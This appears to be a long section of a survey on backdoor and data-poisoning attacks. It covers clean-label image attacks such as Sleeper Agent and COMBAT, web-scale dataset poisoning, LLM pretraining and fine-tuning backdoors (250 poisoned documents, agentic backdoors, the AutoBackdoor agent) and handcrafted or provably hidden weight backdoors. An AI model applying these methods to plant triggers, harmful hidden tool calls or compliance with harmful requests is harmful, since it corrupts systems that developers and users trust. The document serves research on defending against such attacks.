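Reviewers are less likely to find a visible trigger when so few images are poisoned. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images has about a 67% chance of missing all 20 poisoned ones. At the 10% rate in Li and colleagues' main experiments, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain several poisoned images.

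Although the method poisons only 20 images, Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the entire clean training set and alter any image in it, such as someone who republishes a public dataset. The insider in Chen, Liu and colleagues' 2017 study, who saw none of the other training data, could not have chosen images this way. The 20 images also have wrong labels, and Yang and colleagues leave clean-label attacks to future work. *Checkerboard* (2026), which keeps the labels correct and computes its trigger from a formula without training a surrogate model, reports success rates of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10, also with 20 poisoned images.

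## Sleeper Agent and COMBAT: using a stand-in model in place of the victim's

Data poisoning is hardest when the attacker must leave every label correct and the victim trains an unknown network from scratch. With correct labels, the model can learn to recognise an airplane by its wings and ignore the trigger. An attacker who controls training could watch for this and adjust the trigger, as LIRA does, but one who only supplies data has to finish the trigger before training starts.

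Sleeper Agent and COMBAT use a surrogate model, which the attacker trains privately to imitate the victim's training. The attacker optimises the poisoned images against the surrogate and relies on them also working against the victim's network.

### A trigger that never appears in the training set

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) makes small changes to correctly labelled images of the target class. None of these images contains the trigger, a small colourful patch that the attacker adds only to pictures sent to the finished model. The patch makes the model assign images from one chosen source class to the target class, for example classifying dogs as cats. The attack targets image classifiers and is unrelated to a later, similarly named paper on language models.

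An earlier attack also kept its trigger out of the training data, but it worked only when the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network that the attacker knew. When Souri and colleagues tested it on networks trained from scratch, it succeeded about 4% of the time. Turner, Tsipras and Madry's label-consistent attack did no better once its visible patch was made faint enough to meet the same limit on pixel changes.

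That limit is 16 of 255 brightness levels for each colour value, compared with about one level for LIRA. The patch used in the attack itself has no such limit. On CIFAR-10 it covers 8×8 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture, so anyone looking at the model's inputs could see it.

### Matching gradients

The attacker wants pixel changes that will make a model trained on the changed images misclassify patched dogs. Solving this exactly would require calculating how each pixel affects an entire training run, which is impractical for a deep network, so gradient matching uses single training steps instead.

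A gradient gives the direction in which a model's parameters would have to move to increase its loss, and each training step moves them roughly the opposite way. Let u be the gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels. Let v be the gradient from patched source images with the target label, which would teach the backdoor directly but never enter the training set. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

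A = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The fraction is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a model with two parameters, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) give A = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, so the model learns most of the backdoor from a step that helps it recognise the poisoned cats. With v = (−4, 3), A is 1 and the model learns none of the backdoor from that step.

Both gradients depend on the model's current parameters. A surrogate trained on clean images gives the right gradients for a clean model, but the victim will train on the poisoned images and end up with different parameters. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the latest poisoned data every 50 steps, four times in total during the 250 optimisation steps. They also choose to poison the images with the largest gradients, since these have the most influence on training.

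On CIFAR-10, retraining alone raised the attack's success rate from 34% to 59%, and image selection alone raised it to 63%. Using both raised it to 85%. Eight retrainings instead of four added only about one percentage point.

Retraining the surrogate also takes much of the computation. The surrogate trains for 40 passes through the data at the start and 40 more at each retraining, for a total of 200, compared with 80 for the victim's model.

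### How well Sleeper Agent works

The 85% figure comes from poisoning 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with a surrogate of the same architecture as the victim's model. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Success fell with fewer poisoned images or smaller changes:

| Images poisoned (limit of 16 levels) | Attack success rate | Largest change (500 images) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7% | 8 levels | 37.3% |
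| 100 | 49.8% | 10 levels | 55.8% |
| 250 | 72.5% | 12 levels | 63.3% |
| 500 | 85.3% | 16 levels | 85.3% |

The success rates behind these averages vary widely between runs. Souri and colleagues report success above 95% in most trials, so some of the others must have done far worse to bring the average down to 85%. They attribute much of the variation to the randomly chosen pairs of classes, because in some classes a large object dominates the picture even with the patch on it.

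On the full ImageNet dataset, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 44% of the time against a ResNet-18 and 41% of the time against a MobileNetV2. The poisoned models were two to three percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. However, the clean figures match those of publicly released models, so a different training recipe may explain part of the gap.

Success fell much further when the surrogate and the victim's model had different architectures. All of these results are for CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned:

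| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim, with retraining | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
| One ResNet-18, with retraining | same as above | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Several architectures, victim's excluded, no retraining | 63.1% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Several architectures, victim's included, no retraining | 68.5% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

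With a single ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the attack therefore loses more than half of its success against the other two architectures, and a mixed group of surrogates recovers part of that loss. The loss is smaller in the opposite direction, where a single VGG11 surrogate gave 57.5% success against a ResNet-18, about a third less than a matching surrogate. The mixed groups might have done better with retraining, which raised success from 75% to 88% for a group of four ResNet-18 models, but retraining every member multiplies the computation required.

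The attacker in the experiments does not know the victim's model but has the victim's whole training set, and uses it to train the surrogate and pick the most influential images. Souri and colleagues describe an attacker who spreads altered pictures through social media. Such a person would rarely have the rest of the data the victim collects.

Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, extend gradient matching to triggers that are real objects, such as sunglasses or a tennis ball. Their poisoned images do not contain the object either. The attacker photographs the source class with the object under varied conditions and computes the second gradient from those photos. To keep the surrogate close to the victim's model, they combine retraining, groups of models and snapshots from different stages of training. They assume more knowledge than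 Sleeper Agent does, namely that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and that the victim starts from a pretrained network.

### COMBAT: a generator trained on a rehearsal

The input-aware attack and LIRA train a trigger generator jointly with the victim's model. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trains one with a surrogate model instead. As in LIRA, the generator and the classifier depend on each other, and Huynh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

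Their generator adds noise of up to 10 brightness levels to an image. A filter removes the finest detail from the noise, and a slight blur then smooths the result, because a detector that looks for unnatural fine detail had caught every unfiltered trigger. The attacker first trains an ordinary clean classifier and then repeats two steps on small batches of images:

1. The surrogate trains on a batch in which some target-class images carry the current trigger. All labels stay correct, as they will in the victim's dataset.
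2. The generator trains to make the surrogate assign the target label to triggered images of every class. It also has to keep the noise small and leave the clean classifier's answers correct.

The attacker then discards the surrogate, uses the generator to poison part of the target class, and releases the dataset. They keep the generator to add triggers to new images later.

The clean classifier is there to stop the generator from cheating. Without it, the generator learned to produce adversarial examples, which fool models that have no backdoor. Huynh and colleagues checked this by training victims on CIFAR-10 with and without poisoned images:

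| Victim's model | No clean classifier: poisoned | No clean classifier: not poisoned | With clean classifier: poisoned | With clean classifier: not poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant | 94.7% | 91.3% | 97.7% | 6.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.9% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 13.7% |
| VGG13 | 93.2% | 79.8% | 97.1% | 4.6% |

A NeurIPS reviewer had objected that the input-aware attack might achieve little more than adversarial examples would, and this comparison addresses that kind of objection. It shows that COMBAT's success comes almost entirely from the poisoned data, and that a generator trained without this safeguard can reach a 95% success rate while the backdoor contributes almost nothing.

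### How well the rehearsal transfers

The surrogate in these experiments was always a ResNet-18 or a close variant. The attack nevertheless worked on most other architectures:

| Dataset | Same architecture | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet-10 | 83.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% | 23.1% |
| CelebA | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

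COMBAT transfers much better than Sleeper Agent does from a single surrogate, probably because COMBAT's training images contain the trigger, so any network that trains on them can learn it directly. Sleeper Agent depends on matching gradients, which vary with the architecture. COMBAT also poisons more images.

The exception is the transformer trained on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the dataset's 13,000 training images were too few to train a transformer properly. This explanation is only partly convincing, because that transformer classified 81% of clean images correctly, while the CIFAR-10 transformer learned the backdoor despite classifying only 77% correctly.

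At the 5% poisoning rate, half of the target class's images carried the trigger, because a clean-label attacker can poison only that class and it makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. With 25 poisoned images and a limit of 16 levels, the attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time. Sleeper Agent reached 9.1% in the same test, although Huynh and colleagues had changed its evaluation to count successes on the triggered test set instead of a sample of source-class images.

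COMBAT shows that an attacker can train a trigger generator without access to the victim's training run. However, the attacker must train three networks before the victim trains a fourth, and cannot check whether the backdoor works until the victim's model is in use. As in Sleeper Agent, the attacker also needs the complete training set for this advance training.

### Fixed or sample-specific triggers

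COMBAT's trigger varies from image to image, and Pang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Guided Hybrid Triggers for Robust Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this makes a clean-label backdoor harder to learn. A fixed pattern gives the model the same signal in every poisoned airplane image. Sample-specific noise is weaker and more scattered, so the model tends to rely on the airplane's wings and fuselage instead, an effect known as feature suppression. But a fixed pattern is easier for people and defences to find, so the attacker must trade ease of learning against stealth.

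Their own comparison supports this only in part. It includes BAAT, which uses changes of artistic style as a sample-specific trigger:

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | fixed | 98.8% | 82.4% | 100% |
| Sleeper Agent | fixed | 94.6% | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| COMBAT | sample-specific | 99.1% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| BAAT | sample-specific | 97.2% | 98.9% | 72.5% |
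| Equal mixture | both | 85.7% | 69.8% | 98.5% |
| Hybrid with mask | both | 99.7% | 87.8% | 100% |

On CelebA, the label-consistent attack beats both sample-specific attacks, as the argument predicts. On ImageNet-10, BAAT does best and COMBAT matches the label-consistent attack. Sleeper Agent's low scores are weak evidence about fixed triggers in general, because its training images do not contain the trigger. It was also designed for one source class, whereas Pang and colleagues counted success on all classes other than the target. A trigger's strength and how it enters the training data seem to matter at least as much as whether it varies between images.

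The hybrid attack in the last row combines a fixed pattern δ with generated noise g(x), using a mask m that a third network draws for each image:

T(x) = x + m ⊙ g(x) + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

The fixed pattern dominates where m is close to 0, and the noise dominates where m is close to 1. An equal mixture of the two did worse than COMBAT on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, so just adding a fixed pattern does not help. Training tended to settle on one component and neglect the other, so Pang and colleagues penalise the generator unless the combined trigger works better than either part alone. Without that penalty, attack success on ImageNet-10 fell from 87.8% to 76.9%.

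The hybrid trigger also reached 98.0% success on a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. COMBAT reached 87.1% in its own test, but the hybrid could change pixels by up to 16 levels, compared with 10 for COMBAT, so the fixed pattern may not explain the whole gain. As with COMBAT, the attacker has the full dataset and a private surrogate but cannot see the victim's training.

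### A clean model as the stand-in

*DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) also assumes an attacker who can change only the data, but it relabels the poisoned images to the target class. This makes it a dirty-label attack and avoids the difficulty that Sleeper Agent and COMBAT face. It is relevant here because it replaces the backdoored surrogate with a calculation.

The calculation assumes that the victim's model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose a share ρ of the training set is poisoned, and let p and q be how densely clean and triggered images occur around some point in the space of possible images. The share of training images near that point that carry the trigger is

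ρq ÷ (ρq + (1 − ρ)p)

With ρ = 1% and equal densities, this is 1%, so the trigger would rarely make a perfect model choose the target label there. Where triggered images are 1,000 times as dense as clean ones, it is 10 ÷ 10.99, or 91%. The attacker should therefore move triggered images to places where clean images are rare. This also protects clean accuracy, because few clean images fall there.

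The attacker trains one network to estimate the ratio of the two densities and another to generate the trigger, with an ordinary clean classifier as a guide. At a poisoning rate of 1% and a limit of 4 brightness levels, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Making the trigger generator took 162 minutes, compared with 152 for LIRA and under a minute for a white square.

The quality of the clean classifier hardly affected the initial success rate, which stayed above 99% even when Wang and colleagues used a very small network. It did matter once the victim fine-tuned the model on clean data. After one such fine-tuning, the backdoor made with the largest classifier still worked 78.7% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the one made with the smallest. Measuring only the success rate before any defense would therefore miss much of the benefit of a good stand-in.

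### Can an attacker do without the training set?

Sleeper Agent, COMBAT and the hybrid attack all need the victim's data to train their surrogates. Other researchers have tried to reduce this requirement. *Narcissus* (2022) tests whether images of the target class alone are enough, and *Wicked Oddities* (2024) considers a supplier who has only images of that class and chooses which of them to poison.

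Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DFB*, claim to go further, with the first clean-label attack that needs no access to the training set. Their attacker knows only that the victim's model will recognise, say, frogs. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker collects public pictures from a different dataset and trains a classifier to separate frogs from everything else.
2. A generator learns to make changes that hide the frogs' features from this classifier.
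3. The attacker either picks the most effective of these changes as a fixed trigger or runs the generator on each image to be poisoned.

The claim holds for the design of the fixed trigger, which uses only public pictures, but not for the other version, whose algorithm takes the victim's training images as input. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues also add the triggers to target-class images in the victim's training set, so someone must be able to alter those images. An outsider could instead add the trigger to their own frog photographs and contribute them, as the paper's threat model suggests, but Ma and colleagues do not report testing this.

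The fixed trigger succeeded 98.8% of the time with 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and 77.8% of the time with 25 on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are not directly comparable with COMBAT's, because the attacker strengthens the trigger when using it against the finished model. The paper gives the CIFAR-10 poisoning rate as 0.1% in one place and 0.05% in another, but 50 of 50,000 images is 0.1%.

*Checkerboard* separates the two kinds of access more clearly, because the attacker designs the trigger without any images or surrogate and needs images of the target class only to put the trigger on them. The trigger alternates between lighter and darker pixels, which stands out from natural variation because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness.

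*Checkerboard* measures how much a pattern δ stands out using δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where Σ describes how pixels vary together. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, brightening both by one unit gives a score of about 1.05. Brightening one by one unit and darkening the other by one unit gives 20. Under a simple model of how neighbouring pixels relate, the best pattern for a whole image is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide.

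On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, *Checkerboard* reports a success rate of over 83% with 520 poisoned images. That is 0.4% of the dataset, but 40% of the target class if the classes are equal in size. So a clean-label attack can be effective without a surrogate, at least with a fixed trigger, but the attacker may still need to alter a large part of one class.

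## Poisoned web data and language models

Sleeper Agent, COMBAT and the other data-poisoning attacks assume that an attacker can get altered examples into the victim's training set. This is hard with a fixed file of 50,000 pictures, but easier when a model learns from billions of pictures or documents from the open web, because anyone can publish more and nobody can check them all by hand.

### How much of a dataset an outsider could change

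In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of several well-known datasets an outsider could have altered. Many large image datasets contain web addresses and captions but not the pictures. Someone who downloads the pictures years later may get different ones than the dataset's makers saw, because some addresses have lapsed and now belong to someone else.

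For each of ten datasets, an attacker with $1,000 could have gained control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images. A table in the revised paper gives lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures, would have cost about $60. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of one dataset's images on the day it was released.

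To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of trials, the model gave a preselected image the wrong label they had chosen. These attacks targeted single images and used no trigger, so they show that this kind of access is enough for poisoning but do not test a backdoor. The attacker could change the images but not the captions, which is the reverse of label-only access.

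Text datasets often include Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. A harmful edit can remain in a snapshot after volunteers have undone it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia's edit history that an attacker could have affected 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

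They searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had already done this and found none. Only one address looked suspicious, and it belonged to a domain reseller and returned advertisements.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. The researchers also added hash checking as an option in the most popular download program. Checking hashes is effective but discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though website owners may only have resized or re-encoded them. Hashes also cannot protect a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

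### A few hundred documents

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Earlier studies of poisoning at this stage, called pretraining, usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

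Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, then random tokens. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and even a rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size.

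The larger models had also trained on more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so their size could have cancelled out the dilution of the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack's success still depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen.

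The results were much the same for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger, with a success rate above 80%, took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the rest of the training stays the same. In another test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch also made each one less effective. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training.

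### Why a count differs from a percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The table compares this fixed number with the older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the text. The last row is an extrapolation to a much larger training set than any in the study:

| Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
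| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.0000042% | about 6 million |

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, a developer gains protection just by collecting more text. Publishing six million poisoned documents would take a large operation, which somebody might notice. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, more text does not protect the developer, and collecting from more websites gives the attacker more places to publish. Experiments on the usual image benchmarks, with poisoning rates of up to 10%, cannot show which case holds because the datasets stay the same size.

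Diluting the poisoned documents with clean text probably fails because clean text almost never contains the trigger. A billion more ordinary sentences give the model no examples of what should follow "SUDO" in angle brackets, so they do not counteract what it learned from the poisoned documents.

General damage to a model behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without planting a backdoor and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

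Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Both C and a varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. For this kind of harm, the percentage matters, and adding clean text does dilute it.

### From the web into the training set

Anthropic points out in its own summary of the 250-document study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular document into the training set, not the exact number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer.

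Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to public comment sections gets that far. They simulated the process on stored web pages and posted nothing on real sites:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
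| The page passes the language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider posting at that scale feasible with automation. But their test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents.

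The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that are not visible in a stored page. Developers could lower the rate by removing comments before training, and website owners could lower it by requiring people to log in. Attackers could not use advertisements, because the pages the crawler saves do not include their text.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model preferred that company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Poisoned text in the training set may therefore have little effect on the finished product, at least when it promotes a general opinion and has no trigger.

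### Harder behaviours need more poison

Producing gibberish is a mild behaviour and easy to learn. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says their result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

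In Souly and colleagues' tests, further training mostly removed the German-language backdoor. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples cut its success rate to below 30%, and for a smaller open model the rate fell almost to zero. The corrective examples were German questions with English answers, so they targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who did not know about the backdoor might have no such examples.

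*SilentCall* (2026) tested a harder behaviour, in which a model that can operate software makes a hidden call to one of its tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack needed many more of them. No run with fewer than 750 produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common only at about 1,000. This is weaker evidence than the earlier fine-tuning results that the required number is fixed, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

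Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take a harmful action on the user's machine. With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, or roughly 500,000 short documents, it worked on 10.5% of test prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked on 1.4% in a single training run. These figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

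These results show that a backdoor can survive clean training, but they do not suggest that a few hundred poisoned documents would produce a reliable backdoor of this kind. They also cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

Larger models seem to be easier to backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate with the rare string rose from 2.1% in the smallest model to 10.5% in the largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studied small add-ons that modify a model, found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. But Graf and colleagues found that opinions faded more in larger models during fine-tuning. The trigger may explain the difference, because ordinary conversations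 can correct a general preference but rarely include the string that activates a backdoor.

### Why a rare phrase is usually enough

An attacker who writes text doesn't need a trigger generator, because a phrase that hardly anybody else uses can serve as the trigger. Such a phrase gives the model a clear signal and rarely sets off the backdoor by accident. It also reaches the model exactly as typed, whereas LIRA's faint noise can disappear when somebody saves the image. Designers of image triggers also have to hide their change among pixels that people can see and programs can measure.

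Models can learn to recognize a trigger phrase quite precisely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned to make it answer harmful requests that included three unusual Latin-sounding words. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and with none that did not. Given a similar phrase instead, it behaved normally 93% of the time.

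Trigger design matters again when someone examines the text. A reviewer can notice a string of odd symbols, and a filter can look for improbable words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but kept about two thirds of the claims that favoured one company.

An attacker may also want other people to set off the backdoor unknowingly, so the trigger must consist of words those people would use anyway. Besides fixed phrases, researchers have tried using sentence structures, writing styles, punctuation and strings that depend on the rest of the input as triggers. Input-dependent strings are the textual equivalent of sample-specific image triggers.

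Hu and colleagues compared their rare string with an ordinary one, a type of file path that would naturally appear in some users' requests. Both tests used a poisoning rate of 0.1%:

| Model size | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The file path worked much better than the rare string, even with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text. But the triggers differed in more than wording. The path was part of what the user was asking about, while the rare string appeared in material attached to an unrelated task, which the agent had to abandon to follow the backdoor. The results show that a natural trigger can work very well, but not that natural wording was the reason.

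Natural triggers also have a disadvantage for the attacker, because the more often people use a phrase, the more often they see the hidden behaviour and the more likely one of them is to report it.

### An agent that writes the poison

Writing natural triggers and hundreds of believable examples by hand used to take a lot of time. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates this work with a language-model agent. A person supplies a topic and the behaviour they want. The agent proposes a trigger phrase, writes the poisoned examples, revises or discards any that look unnatural, and then starts the fine-tuning.

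In one test, the words "fast food" were meant to make a model recommend McDonald's. In another, the trigger made it assert that McDonald's is a famous AI company. Li and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones and measured these success rates:

| Task and model | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, Llama 3.1 | 60.7% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
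| Recommendation, Mistral | 46.3% | 74.1% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Recommendation, Qwen 2.5 | 30.8% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |
| False claim, Llama 3.1 | 25.5% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| False claim, Mistral | 60.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False claim, Qwen 2.5 | 13.1% | 23.3% | 43.7% | 63.1% |

The main results for the recommendation task include no figure for a model without a backdoor. Such a model might well mention McDonald's when asked about fast food, so part of the success at 10 examples may not come from the poison. The false claim is a better test because a model without a backdoor is unlikely to make it.

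The agent did worst at a longer task, in which a trigger in a scientific paper was meant to produce a favourable review. Its success rate was only 56%, even when half of the training examples were poisoned. Li and colleagues suggest that a short phrase has less influence in such a long document.

The agent's triggers were harder to detect than manually designed ones, but no more reliable. With 100 examples in the recommendation task, a fixed word at the start of the prompt succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama 3.1, compared with 89.0% for the agent's trigger. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect poisoned prompts, it flagged nearly all of those with crude fixed triggers, 40% to 70% of those from more careful manual methods, and 5% to 8% of the agent's.

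The agent took about 21 minutes to complete one attack with 100 poisoned examples, at a cost of about $0.02 in language model fees and roughly $0.30 for computing. A person still had to choose the goal and, for the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, upload the data by hand.

These costs do not include getting the examples into anyone else's training set. In the experiments, the attacker assembled the whole fine-tuning set and started the training, as a malicious model builder could. An outsider could use the same agent to write the poisoned text, but would still need to get it collected by crawlers and past the filters.

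## Attackers who arrive after training

An attacker who poisons training data has to act before the model learns from it, but two other kinds of attacker can act after training. Attackers with weight access edit the finished model, while those with query-only access can only exploit behaviour it already has.

### Setting the weights by hand

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) plants backdoors by editing a trained network's weights directly, without a training run or poisoned examples. The attacker could be someone who reposts a published model or an insider at the company that owns it. In the experiments, 50 to 250 images similar to the training data were enough to guide the edits.

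The idea comes from logic circuits. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Other weights and biases give "or" and "not", and a network of such neurons can in principle check for any trigger.

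A trained network already uses many of its neurons, so the attacker has to find some that the network does not need. Hong and colleagues switched neurons off one at a time to find those that could be removed without reducing accuracy. From these they picked the few that reacted most differently to images with and without the trigger, strengthened the weights that widened the difference, and connected the neurons to the target label. They could also replace one of the network's image filters with a copy of the trigger, since a filter responds most strongly to a pattern that matches it.

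The attack success rate was at least 96% in every reported case, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. These cases exclude combinations of network and trigger where neither handcrafting nor ordinary poisoning worked. Editing took a few minutes for small networks and an hour for a face-recognition network.

Attackers who handcraft a backdoor sometimes still design a trigger. For the face-recognition network and the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues first adjusted the trigger to produce a strong reaction at a chosen layer, then edited only the layers after it. They say this unifies adversarial examples and backdoors, because the attacker searches for an input that disturbs the model and then changes the model to amplify the disturbance.

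### A backdoor with a proof of undetectability

Hong and colleagues found that their edits did not stand out in the distribution of weights, but another test might still detect them. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out detection by any efficient test.

Their attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier, which turn the image's features into a label. For each neuron it edits, the list of weights w becomes

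w + η + ξ·s

Here η is random noise on every weight, s is a secret direction involving only a few features, and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the neuron responds to that direction. The attacker optimises a trigger that shifts an image's features along s, and the edited weights pass the shift on to the target label. Clean images should have only a small component along s, so the edit hardly affects them. The attacker adds the noise to hide the term ξ·s.

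In the proof, a detector receives either the backdoored model or a copy of the original model with only the noise added, and must determine which one it has. It has access to every parameter and a description of the attack, but not to the secret direction, the trigger or the target label. Choudhary and colleagues prove that no algorithm running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size) can keep a constant advantage over random guessing as the layers get wider.

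This result depends on several assumptions:

- Detecting extra variation along a few unknown coordinates in random data, a problem called sparse PCA, is hard for any efficient algorithm. Nobody has proved this, but it follows from a widely believed conjecture about finding hidden groups in random networks.
- The secret term is weak enough compared with the noise.
- The original model classifies nearly all images by a clear margin, and the noise is too small to overturn those answers. Otherwise the noise-only copy might not count as a clean model.
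- The number of edited layers stays fixed as they get wider.

The second assumption is a problem for the models tested in the paper. Let θ be the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise on each weight. The theorem requires θ to become small compared with k·√(log d ÷ m), where d is the number of features, k is the number the secret direction involves, and m is the number of edited neurons. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, d is 512, k is 22 and m is 10, so that expression is about 17. According to the figures in the paper's appendix, θ was at least 419 × 22, or about 9,200.

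Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ did not grow faster than k from one network to another, which is compatible with a theorem about ever wider layers. But such a theorem does not guarantee that an edit to a particular model of ordinary width stays hidden. At θ = 9,200, the secret term contributes about 18 times as much to the squared size of the edit as the noise on all 512 weights together. A defender who had the original weights could subtract them and would probably see that the edited neurons had all moved along nearly the same line, even though the proof is supposed to cover such defenders.

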